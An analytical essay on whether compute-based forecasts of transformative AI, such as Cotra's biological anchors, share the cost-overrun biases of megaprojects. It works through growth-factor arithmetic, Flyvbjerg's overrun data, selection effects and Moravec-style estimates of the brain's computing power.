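# Do compute-based forecasts of transformative AI share the biases of megaproject cost estimates?

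## How a compute-based forecast works, and how an error in cost becomes an error in date

A compute-based forecast predicts that advanced AI will arrive when developers can afford enough computation to train it. The forecaster estimates how much computation the training would need and how fast the amount developers can afford is growing, then calculates the year in which they could afford the required amount. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is the best-known example. It uses the human brain as a guide to how much computation is needed.

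A compute-based forecast resembles an early estimate for a bridge or a power station in form, because both predict the cost and completion date of something very large that nobody has yet built. Planners of large projects usually set the cost too low and the date too early. To see whether AI forecasters do the same, one has to know how an error in cost changes the date, because some errors barely move it and others move it by a decade.

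### The quantities

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP measure an amount of computation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed. A cluster of chips running at 10^18 FLOP/s for a hundred days performs about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Brain-based forecasts use both units, since they start from the speed at which a brain might be said to compute and end with the total computation needed to train a machine.

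The totals are so large that forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Cotra assumed that a leading training run in 2020 used about 10^23 FLOP. Cotra's middle estimates for training a model comparable to the brain ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well.

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same result with less computation. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical computation by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If 2026 algorithms need a tenth of the computation that 2020 algorithms needed, a run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 10^27 in 2020 terms. The training requirement must use the same base year, which is why Cotra estimated what training would take with 2020 algorithms. A forecaster who both lowers the requirement and raises effective compute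 for the same algorithmic improvement counts it twice.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016) set out this idea for Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Cotra forecasts something narrower, a single "transformative model" that would have that effect through many copies running at once.

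Others set an economic threshold, and the probability depends on which definition is used. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports on a 2022 forecasting tournament that defined transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. The median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave that a 3.75% chance by 2070. The same group gave a 13% chance to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or a comparably profound transformation.

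### From an amount of computation to a date

Let R be the compute requirement, C the effective compute of today's largest training run, and g the growth factor, the number by which effective compute is multiplied each year. After one year the largest run has C × g, and after T years it has C × g^T. The forecast date is the moment when C × g^T equals R. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the wait in years:

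T = ln(R/C) / ln(g)

The numerator is the growth in effective compute still needed, and the denominator is the growth per year, both on a logarithmic scale. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, calls this step "simple division" and puts the gap at twelve orders of magnitude, from roughly 10^23 to 10^35 FLOP. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the wait would be twelve years.

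Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* presents the same calculation in dollars. In 2021, training a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks lasting days or months would have cost roughly a million trillion dollars, far more than the world's wealth. Cheaper chips and better software reduce that cost, while the amount laboratories can spend is projected to rise towards $1 trillion and beyond. The forecast date is when the cost no longer exceeds what laboratories can spend.

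The growth factor is itself a product:

g = s × p × r × a

Here s is the yearly growth in spending on chips and data centres, p the growth in the computation that a dollar buys, r the growth in the length of training runs, and a the growth in algorithmic efficiency. Multiplying the first three gives the growth in physical computation. Astral Codex Ten, drawing on measurements from the 2020s, estimates that physical computation grows by a factor of 3.6 a year and algorithmic efficiency by 3.0, for a combined g of 10.7 after rounding. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, get a similar figure, 11.25, by multiplying 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, and they round it down to 10. They warn that the uncertainties in these factors also compound.

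A forecaster can easily count a contribution twice in such a product. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, the cost of training grows 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Together these multiply to 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that the dashboard reports. Longer training runs contributed to that growth, but they also cost more, so the 3.5 already includes their effect. Run length should be a separate factor only when "spending" means money spent on hardware.

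Price data can mislead in a similar way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year in the price of getting a fixed level of performance from a model, but attributes only about a threefold yearly gain to algorithms. The rest reflects better hardware, pricing decisions and extra training that makes a model cheaper to run. Using the raw fall in price as the value of *a* would produce a date that is far too early.

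Older forecasts had a much smaller g. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended the model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. Coincidentally, this equals the measured growth of physical computation alone. Even 3.6 looks too high for the later years of the 2020 forecast. Cotra assumed that after 2025 spending would double every 2 years, the price of computation would halve every 2.5, and the computation needed for a given result would halve every 2 to 3.5. A quantity that doubles every d years grows by a factor of 2^(1/d) a year, so together these rates multiply effective compute by between 2.3 and 2.6 a year. At 2.4 a year, growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 32 years. Counting from 2020, that is close to the median of 2052 that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists for Cotra's model. The match is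 partly luck, because Cotra assumed faster growth before 2025 and a levelling off later.

### Overruns, underruns and the conversion

An overrun is a forecast error in which the actual cost is higher, or the actual date later, than a stated baseline. An underrun is the opposite. The baseline matters because forecasts, like budgets, change. Cotra gave a median date of 2050 in 2020 and moved it to 2040 in 2022. Arrival in 2045 would be an underrun of five years against the first date and an overrun of five years against the second.

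Researchers who study projects call an estimate optimistic when its cost is too low or its date too early. The word must keep that meaning when applied to AI, so someone who dreads transformative AI and expects it in 2030 has made an optimistic forecast if it arrives in 2045. Karnofsky avoids this awkwardness by calling a forecast "too aggressive" if it predicts transformative AI sooner than is realistic, which produces an overrun, and "too conservative" if it predicts it later than is realistic.

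A report that training now costs far more than forecasters expected could mean either a later date or an earlier one, depending on why spending rose. If a laboratory paid twice the expected price for the same computation, that is a cost overrun, and it delays the date. But if the laboratory spent twice as much because it bought twice the computation, the date moves closer.

Now suppose that the true requirement is k times the forecast one. The wait becomes ln(kR/C) / ln(g), and subtracting the original wait leaves

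delay = ln(k) / ln(g)

The delay is the same if the requirement was right but computation costs k times the forecast price, because a given budget then buys 1/k as much computation and effective compute has to grow by a further factor of k. If k is below 1, the date moves earlier. A requirement half as large as forecast makes it 3.5 months earlier if effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, and 6.5 months earlier if it grows by a factor of 3.6.

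| Error or distance | g = 10.7 | g = 3.6 | g = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost overrun of 62% (k = 1.62) | 2.4 months | 4.5 months | 6.6 months |
| Requirement 10 times the forecast | 1.0 years | 1.8 years | 2.6 years |
| Requirement 1,000 times the forecast | 2.9 years | 5.4 years | 7.9 years |
| Whole wait across 12 orders of magnitude | 11.7 years | 21.6 years | 31.6 years |

A cost overrun of 62%, well within the range that studies of large projects report, can ruin a railway's finances, but it shifts the date in a compute-based forecast by only a few months, because the available compute grows several-fold each year. Cotra's middle estimates for a brain-like model span seven orders of magnitude, and even that full range corresponds to 6.8 years at the fast growth rate and 12.6 years at 3.6 times a year. If the bias of megaprojects entered these forecasts only through the price of computation,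 and at its usual size, it would hardly change the date.

An error in the growth factor g, by contrast, rescales the whole wait. If the forecaster used g and the true factor is g′, the true wait is the forecast wait multiplied by ln(g)/ln(g′). Raising g from 3.6 to 10.7 cuts any wait by 46%. For a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, that shortens the wait by 9.9 years. With g at 3.6, the requirement would have to be wrong by a factor of about 300,000 to shift the date as far.

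A single component of g can account for much of this error. Astral Codex Ten compares the 30% yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency used in the older forecasts with a measured 200%. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, covering the twelve orders of magnitude takes about 18 years at the 30% rate and just under 12 at the 200% rate.

The tournament Hadshar describes is an example in the opposite direction. Hadshar and the organisers kept Cotra's distribution for the requirement and used the superforecasters' median expectations about spending, prices and algorithms for the rest of the model. The median date moved from 2050 to around 2090. Most of the change came from the superforecasters' expectations of slower growth in spending and a slower fall in the price of computation, although they were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms.

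An error in g moves the forecast date less when less growth remains. With one order of magnitude to go, the difference between a g of 3.6 and a g of 10.7 moves the date by ten months, while a tenfold error in the requirement still moves it by one to two years. The main risk to a forecast therefore shifts from mistakes about growth to mistakes about the requirement as the remaining growth shrinks.

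### Where the conversion fails

The formula treats g as constant. If growth changes over time, the effect of a cost error depends on the growth factor at the end of the wait, when the extra factor of k has to be made up. A ceiling on spending can therefore make the error in date larger, because growth slows once spending reaches it. Cotra capped spending on a training run at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, a level that Epoch AI's summary traces to past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. After reaching the cap, spending could grow only as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year.

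Below the spending ceiling, next year's larger budget covers most of an overrun. At the ceiling, the developer has to wait for cheaper chips and better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that these two alone would still cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. If training followed the same path, a tenfold error in cost would delay the forecast date by 1.7 years. With Cotra's slower rates for prices and algorithms, plus 3% economic growth, the delay would be between 3.5 and 4.6 years. Cotra expected both trends to end eventually. If only economic growth remained, a 62% overrun would delay the date by 16 years and a tenfold one by 78.

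The fourfold figure may be too high if spending has stalled. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as depending only on how much computation researchers have for experiments, so in its model a ceiling on spending would slow algorithmic progress too. The slowdown would be milder if researchers' labour, human or artificial, also contributes to that progress.

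Spending had not hit such a ceiling by late 2026, with training costs still growing 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. But growth at that rate would approach one quickly. The cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to $300 billion, roughly 1% of American GDP, in about four and a half years.

The conversion also fails for construction delays, which move the date directly rather than through a logarithm. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. If the site for a decisive training run takes 50% longer, the run starts a year late. At a growth factor of 10.7, this ordinary overrun moves the date about as much as a tenfold error in cost. One year is an upper limit, because algorithms keep improving during the delay and a smaller site may become sufficient.

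Repeated delays are worse because they make the forecast's growth rate, g, too high. If every step up in physical computation takes 50% longer than planned while algorithms keep their pace, physical computation grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year instead of 3.6. Covering twelve orders of magnitude then takes about 14 years instead of under 12.

### What anyone can score in 2026

Transformative AI had not arrived by December 2026, so nobody can yet measure the error in a forecast of its date. But dated predictions of the inputs can already be compared with records of spending, chip prices, the length and size of training runs and, with more difficulty, algorithmic efficiency. Hadshar could do this for some inputs as early as 2023, when estimates of computation per dollar showed that Cotra's and the superforecasters' predictions were both wrong. Predicted growth rates for the whole period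 from 2025 to 2100 cannot be checked until much later, because a few years of fast growth do not determine a 75-year average.

Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 once measured growth replaces the original inputs. This is good evidence that the original inputs assumed growth that was too slow, but it doesn't show how wrong the original date was, because the new date is also a forecast rather than an outcome.

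Cotra forecast when the necessary computation might become attainable. Karnofsky points out that turning this into a date for transformative AI requires assuming that computing power is the bottleneck. Developers also have to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give a model an enormous number of tries at tasks such as scientific research. If any of that is slow, transformative AI could arrive later than forecast even if every computing input is correct.

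Until transformative AI exists, experience can show that an estimate of the compute requirement was too low, but not that it was too high. Cotra reasoned in 2020 that if 10^23 FLOP were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model, or at least one with massive economic impact. The forecast therefore gave almost no probability to requirements below that level, and reduced probability to those up to 10^27 FLOP. Each larger training run that fails to produce transformative AI rules out a little more of the low end. Estimates of growth rates, by contrast, can already be shown to be too high or too low.

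## What studies of large projects found, and why projects overrun

Most of the evidence that large projects cost more than planned comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies megaprojects at Oxford, and various co-authors. Their first large dataset covers 258 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries. *Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2009) reports average cost overruns of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads. These figures exclude inflation and are relative to the budget at the decision to build. Nine in ten projects overran, and estimates did not improve over the 70 years the data cover.

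The database has since grown to more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a review of the 2023 book by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, reports that 91.5% of the projects went over budget, over schedule or both. The mean cost overrun was 62%. The 91.5% includes even projects that finished under budget but a month late.

### Overruns by type of project

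Overruns differ greatly between types of project. The table combines the transport data with figures from three other sources. The power plant figures come from *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?*, a survey of published studies. The Olympic figure comes from *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (Flyvbjerg, Stewart and Budzier, 2016), and the information technology (IT) figure comes from *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022).

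| Type of project | Projects | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Solar farms | 39 | 1% |
| Wind farms | 35 | 8% |
| Thermal power plants | 36 | 13% |
| Roads | 167 | 20% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% |
| Rail | 58 | 45% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 61 | 71% |
| IT | 4,677 | 80% |
| Nuclear reactors | 180 | 117% |
| Olympic Games | 19 | 156% |

The rows do not all use the same baseline. The Olympic figure starts from the budget in the city's bid, about seven years before the Games, while the IT figure starts from the final business case. London won the 2012 Games with a budget that was far too low, and two years later the organisers roughly doubled it. The final cost was slightly below the new budget, so they announced that the Games had come in under budget.

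The survey of published studies attributes much of the difference between types to familiarity. Standardised work is easier to cost because estimators have data from similar earlier projects. A solar farm, for example, repeats one small unit many times. In a 1973 study of American public projects, one-off buildings such as research facilities and sports arenas overran by 114% on average, against 26% for highways. Projects that need new knowledge also do badly. Costs in 22 American military aircraft and missile programmes grew by 79% after correction for inflation, and the increases tended to be largest in the programmes that went furthest beyond existing technology. Anyone using this record to correct an AI forecast will get very different answers depending on which row of the table they use.

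### Fat tails

In the 2022 study, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the median IT project came in on budget, and that overruns and underruns were about equally common. But the average project cost 1.8 times its estimate, because a minority went far over.

The book's figures for IT show how this happens. According to strategy+business, 18% of IT projects overran by more than 50%, and the average overrun among those was 447%. Those projects add 0.18 × 447, or about 80 percentage points, to the average for all IT projects. If the other 82% had an average overrun of zero, the overall average would be about 80%, which matches the 2022 study.

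Smaller samples show the same pattern. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found an average cost overrun of 27% across 1,471 IT projects, but one project in six overran by 200% on average. The other five-sixths must therefore have averaged about 8% under budget. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) found that the typical public-sector IT project had no cost overrun but took 24% longer than planned. However, 18% of the projects overran their budgets by more than 25%. If the distribution had been thin-tailed, only about 1% of projects would have fallen outside the range from 30% under budget to 25% over.

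A distribution like this has a fat tail, meaning that extreme results are common enough to dominate the average. The worst case in the 2022 data was a software customisation job that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. That one job raises the average overrun of all 4,677 projects by six percentage points.

Statisticians often describe such a tail with a Pareto distribution. Let X be the final cost divided by the estimate, and let m be the point where the tail begins. Then for any x above m,

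P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

The tail exponent α measures how quickly extreme results become rare, so a smaller α means a fatter tail. To see how α affects the average, we can divide the tail into bands, each reaching twice as high as the one before (m to 2m, 2m to 4m, and so on). Each band contains 2^(−α) times as many projects as the previous one, but those projects cost twice as much relative to their estimates. So each band contributes 2^(1−α) times as much to the average as the previous band.

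If α is 2, each band contributes half as much as the one before, so the total is finite. If α is 1, every band contributes the same amount, and because there is no last band, the total is infinite. If α is below 1, the contributions grow from band to band. The distribution therefore has no finite average when α is 1 or less. Any actual list of projects still has an average, but it doesn't converge as the list gets longer, because new extreme cases keep raising it.

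The 2022 study fitted this distribution to projects that cost more than twice their estimate, and its result corresponds to a tail exponent of 1.3. With that exponent, the average cost of these projects is finite, at 8.7 times the estimate, but the variance is infinite. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025) compared 23 types of project and found that only IT had an exponent at or below 1. The sample had 11,011 projects, according to *IT Projects Break all the Rules*, a summary by the consultancy Highberg.

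The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the 2022 data, the exponent depends on where the fit begins, and it drops below 1 when the fit begins between about 7 and 19 times the estimate. Real overruns also have a finite average, even if the fitted curve does not, because clients run out of money or cancel. In practice, even an average from thousands of past cases is a poor guide to the next IT project.

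A fat tail can also produce an average overrun even when the estimator makes no mistake. Estimates in the 2022 data usually gave the most likely cost plus a reserve of at most 15%. When costs can rise much further than they can fall, the most likely cost is lower than the average cost, so estimators who predict the most likely cost correctly will still see overruns on average. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the tail is so fat because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a fault in one forces changes in others. Their computer simulation of such chain reactions produced very large overruns, which shows that the explanation is possible but not that it is correct.

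Even these outliers have a limited effect on a compute-based forecast if they only raise the price of computation. An overrun of 447% multiplies the cost by about 5.5. Under the conversion in the first section, this delays the forecast date by 9 months if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, and by 16 months if it grows 3.6-fold.

### The planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take and what it will cost, even when they know that most similar tasks ran over. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) attributes it to the inside view, in which planners forecast from the details of their own case.

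A planner typically lists the steps of the project, estimates each one and adds them up. The list describes how the project succeeds and leaves out things that could go wrong, because each seems too unlikely to include. But it may be very likely that something will go wrong. With 20 independent risks of 5% each, the chance of at least one occurring is 64%. The planner then adds a reserve for surprises, but adjusts too little from the planned cost, which psychologists call anchoring. In one well-known experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune produce a number and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African. The median answer was 25% among those who saw a 10 and 45% among those who saw a 65.

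In one test of the planning fallacy, psychology students predicted when they would finish their theses. They took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted, and 70% of them finished late. In industry, the RAND Corporation examined 44 chemical plants that used new processes and found that the plants cost more than twice their first estimates. Managers kept underestimating the remaining cost at every later stage.

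Still, students have little experience of writing theses, whereas professional estimators have seen many projects overrun and ought to learn from them. Flyvbjerg raised this objection and noted that forecasters don't name optimism as a main cause of their errors, though people may not notice their own optimism. One possible answer is that planners think the record doesn't apply to their own projects. *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) studies managers' tendency to see their projects as one of a kind, and finds that it correlates with the accuracy of their forecasts and the performance of their projects. But the correlation is hard to interpret, because some projects really are unusual, and those are harder to estimate.

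### Strategic misrepresentation

Planners may also understate costs on purpose. Suppose several cities want money from the same national fund. Each city knows more about its own project than the government does, and a lower estimate improves its chances. The true cost becomes clear only after construction has begun, when stopping would waste what the city has already spent. By then the politician who promoted the project may have left office. Economists call this a principal-agent problem because the government relies on cities that have better information and different interests.

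The best evidence that some forecasts are deliberately skewed is that planners have admitted it. An American planner told the researcher Martin Wachs about repeatedly lowering a project's cost forecasts and raising its passenger forecasts to satisfy an elected official who wanted a federal grant. When the project went over budget, the official blamed the planner's staff for the forecasts.

Joe Cahill, the premier of New South Wales, published a low budget for the Sydney Opera House and had construction start before an election so that no successor could stop it. The building cost 1,400% more than that budget. The architect's son, Kim Utzon, later said that the published figure was an eighth of the real budget, and that the overrun against the real budget was only 100%. If he was right, most of the 1,400% overrun arose because the published budget was never a serious estimate.

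Interviews and famous cases show that misrepresentation happens, but not how much of the average overrun it causes. Sweden provides some evidence that costs can rise without it. The Swedish Transport Administration plans and builds the country's large road and rail projects, and its total budget does not depend on the estimates for individual ones. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, therefore sees no particular reason for the agency to understate costs. Yet its estimates rose by almost 60% on average between a project's first inclusion in the national plan and the point when construction could start. Local supporters of a project may have supplied some of the low early figures, so misrepresentation may have contributed to the rise.

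### Selection of the lowest estimate

Overruns can appear even if every estimator is honest and right on average. Suppose a bridge will cost 100 and five firms estimate the cost independently, with normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20. The expected average of the five estimates is 100, so the group has no bias.

The client picks the lowest. The smallest of five draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.163 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected lowest estimate is

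100 − 1.163 × 20 ≈ 77

If a client budgets for the lowest of five estimates, 77, and the bridge costs 100, the overrun is 30%. This happens even though no firm was optimistic or lied, because the client chose the firm most likely to have greatly underestimated the cost. Economists call this the winner's curse. The overrun is about 13% with two firms and 44% with ten, and it grows with the uncertainty of the estimates. If the client had budgeted for the average of the five estimates, the expected overrun would have been zero.

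The same thing happens when a government chooses between projects. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, proved that if unbiased but uncertain estimates have any influence on which projects go ahead, the chosen projects will turn out worse than predicted on average. They then simulated the effect with 461 road and rail proposals that had competed for places in Sweden's investment plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors and selected the 100 proposals that appeared to have the highest benefit-cost ratios.

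The selected projects overran by about 15% when the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, and by about 30% when it was 50%. Stricter selection increased the overrun, which reached almost 40% when only a tenth of a larger pool went ahead and the standard deviation was 40%. In 21 published studies of real projects, average overruns ranged from 0% to 50%. Selection alone could therefore account for overruns of the usual size, but the simulation cannot show that it did, because nobody knows what the rejected projects would have cost.

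This result undermines one of Flyvbjerg's main arguments, that honest errors would fall about equally on both sides of zero, so a consistent bias must come from optimism or deceit. Honest errors do balance out across all estimates, but not among the ones that people select. Eliasson and Fosgerau add that deceit may still be common, so their result refutes Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion.

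Selection is a much less convincing explanation of the fat tail. In the bridge example, the cost is more than double the lowest estimate in only about 3% of cases. An overrun of 447%, the average among the IT outliers, would occur about once in 9,000 cases. To produce overruns like those in IT projects, the errors in the estimates must have a fat tail even before selection.

### Change of scope

Projects often cost more than estimated because builders make something different from what the estimators priced. Early designs are incomplete, and estimators tend to leave out items that may not be needed and cannot price items nobody has thought of yet. As engineers learn more, they add work more often than they remove it. Later changes also cost more. In software, by one classic estimate, a change costs five times as much during design as it does while developers are settling the requirements,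 and fifty times as much during testing.

Some projects overrun because their designs are improved after the budget is set. When energy prices rose in the 1970s, Sweden's State Power Board redesigned several hydroelectric stations to use more of the available water, which raised both their cost and their output. At Swedish engineering firms, the most important cause of overruns in product development was that the final product did more than the firm had first intended. Such an overrun does not mean that the original product would have cost more than estimated.

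Scope grows most easily when nobody can cancel the project. Eliasson found that the Swedish government rarely drops a project from the national plan, even if the cost rises sharply. Managers therefore have little reason to look for a cheaper design, and municipalities can demand extras in return for the consent the project needs. Eliasson regards this early commitment, or lock-in, as the fundamental problem. It also makes selection worse, because the government effectively chooses projects when the estimates are least certain.

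### The dispute between Flyvbjerg and his critics

In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) rejected both Flyvbjerg's figures and the explanation for them. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*. The two groups disagreed about the baseline, the sample and the causes of overruns.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argued that measuring overruns from the budget at the decision to build inflates them, and preferred to measure from the later budget in the construction contract. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that the contract budget is right for judging contractors. But they wanted to know whether politicians had accurate information when they approved a project, and the contract budget did not exist at that point.

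In Sweden, the measured overrun depends heavily on this choice. The estimates that rose by almost 60% during planning were close to the final cost by the time the government gave the go-ahead. Eliasson compared 276 finished projects with their go-ahead budgets and found an average overrun of only 4%. Swedish planners look accurate by that measure, but they would look badly biased if overruns were counted from the first plan. Flyvbjerg's reason for measuring from the decision to build is sound, but it doesn't settle which decision counts. If governments almost never cancel a project after it enters the plan, they have effectively decided to build it at that point, years before the formal go-ahead.

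Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui objected that the 258 transport projects did not represent all such projects and that many of the figures came from other researchers. They also accused Flyvbjerg of choosing data selectively. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that they had included every project with reliable data, and that combining studies is normal statistical practice. They had acknowledged from the start that the sample was unrepresentative. They argued that it probably understates overruns, because managers of badly run projects are less willing to release their figures. They could not test this explanation, though it is plausible.

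The critics' evidence was weaker. They cited American highway studies, but the projects in those studies cost a few million dollars or less, compared with an average of $349 million in Flyvbjerg's data. They also cited an Australian report that found most projects finished close to their announced cost. However, the report excluded 56 of the most extreme cases from a database of 542, which is a serious flaw if the extremes determine the average. In a smaller set collected by hand for the same report, 65% of projects overran, and the average overrun across the whole set was 52%. In one of Love's earlier studies, 55 of 58 Australian transport projects exceeded even their contract budgets. There is therefore good evidence that most large transport projects overrun, though the exact average is less certain.

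The argument about causes is harder to settle. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui attributed overruns mainly to changes in scope and to complexity, and said that "error or lie" was a false choice. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accepted that scope changes raise costs but denied that they are the root cause. They argued that planners know scope usually grows, so repeated failure to allow for it must come from their judgement or their incentives. They also pointed out that they had always said delusion and deception can both explain overruns. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui replied in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* (2019) that the evidence for the planning fallacy rests on flawed methods.

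Part of this disagreement is about the word "cause". Nobody can predict which geological problem a particular tunnel will meet, but past tunnels show roughly how much such problems cost on average. Flyvbjerg is right that planners could allow for that average, but their failure to do so doesn't show that they were optimistic or deceitful. Projects would also overrun on average if planners reported the most likely cost rather than the average, or if governments happened to select projects with low estimates. Eliasson thinks the cause hardly matters for infrastructure, because governments should reconsider projects when their costs rise, whatever the reason. The cause does matter for AI forecasts, which may share some of these causes but not others.

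### When each cause operates

The following conditions make it possible to check a compute-based forecast for each cause separately.

- The planning fallacy operates when forecasters build an estimate from the steps of a plan and ignore the results of similar cases. It lasts longer if they learn late, or never, how their earlier estimates turned out.
- Strategic misrepresentation requires that forecasters or their employers gain when others believe in a low cost or an early date. The audience must also be unable to check the figure easily, and the penalty for being wrong must be small or distant.
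- Selection produces overruns when several uncertain estimates or projects compete and people favour those with the lowest cost or earliest date. The effect grows with the number of candidates and the size of their errors, and appears when someone measures the results of the chosen ones only.
- Change of scope raises costs when someone fixes the estimate before the design or the goal is settled, and the goal can grow afterwards. It does most damage when the people in charge cannot easily cancel or shrink the project.
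- A skewed distribution causes overruns on average when forecasters give the most likely cost, readers take it for the average, and the cost can rise much further than it can fall.

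## Estimates of the brain's computing power and what happened to them

Forecasters used the price of computing to predict when AI would arrive long before Cotra did, and some of their predicted dates have already passed. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, left the fullest record. He estimated the computing speed of the human brain three times between 1974 and 1998, each time with a price and a date for a machine that could match it. His estimates covered the speed needed to run a human-like mind but not the computation needed to train one, which dominates later forecasts.

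### The retina method

Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand it unusually well, and roboticists had already written programs that do a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, worked through the calculation. About a million nerve fibres run from the retina to the brain, and each one signals an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image. The retina seems to process about ten such images a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

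100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 images a second = 10^9 instructions a second

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Multiplying by that ratio gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second, for the whole brain.

The figure for the retina is fairly reliable, because it comes from real programs doing a comparable task. The step to the whole brain is much less reliable, because it assumes that brain tissue does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. If Moravec had scaled by the number of neurons, which the same paper puts at 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, the ratio would have been 1,000 and the answer 10^12. The volume ratio is also imprecise. With the largest retina that Moravec's description allows, one square centimetre in area and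 half a millimetre thick, the brain would be 30,000 times as big as the retina rather than 100,000.

Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so it would have to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. That is one-thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took the close match as support for the estimate. But one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the match would have supported an estimate ten times higher equally well.

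A second check estimated the brain's computing power from its memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have usually had about one megabyte for each MIPS, which again gives 100 million MIPS. However, Moravec attributed that ratio to what computer buyers find convenient, so there is no strong reason to expect the same ratio in a brain.

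### Why other estimates are so much higher

Moravec's figure allows about one operation a second for each synapse. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil allowed 200, which he multiplied by 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each to get 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he used 10^16, according to Grace (2015), who compared several estimates of the brain's computing power with hardware prices in work for the research group AI Impacts.

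In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, asked how much computing power it would take to emulate a brain by copying its workings, whereas Moravec wanted a program with the same abilities, however it worked. Sandberg and Bostrom's answer depended on how much detail the copy must include. Grace lists estimates for the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop found most plausible, and these run from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s.

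Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy estimated the computing power needed to match the brain's abilities. One of its methods assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and 1 to 100 FLOP to process each signal. Multiplying these gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be necessary.

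| Estimate | What the computer must reproduce | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | The brain's switching operations | 10^12 |
| Moravec, 1988 | What the brain does, scaled up from the retina | 10^13 |
| Moravec, 1998 | The same, scaled by volume | 10^14 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | The tasks a brain can perform | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | What the brain does, counted by synapse | 10^16 |
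| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | A network of spiking neurons | 10^18 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Electrical activity inside each neuron | 10^22 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | The chemistry inside each cell | 10^25 |

Physics gives a reason to treat the bottom row differently from the top. At body temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot be performing 10^25 operations a second. A digital computer would need that many to simulate the brain's chemistry, but an AI that works in some other way would not necessarily need them.

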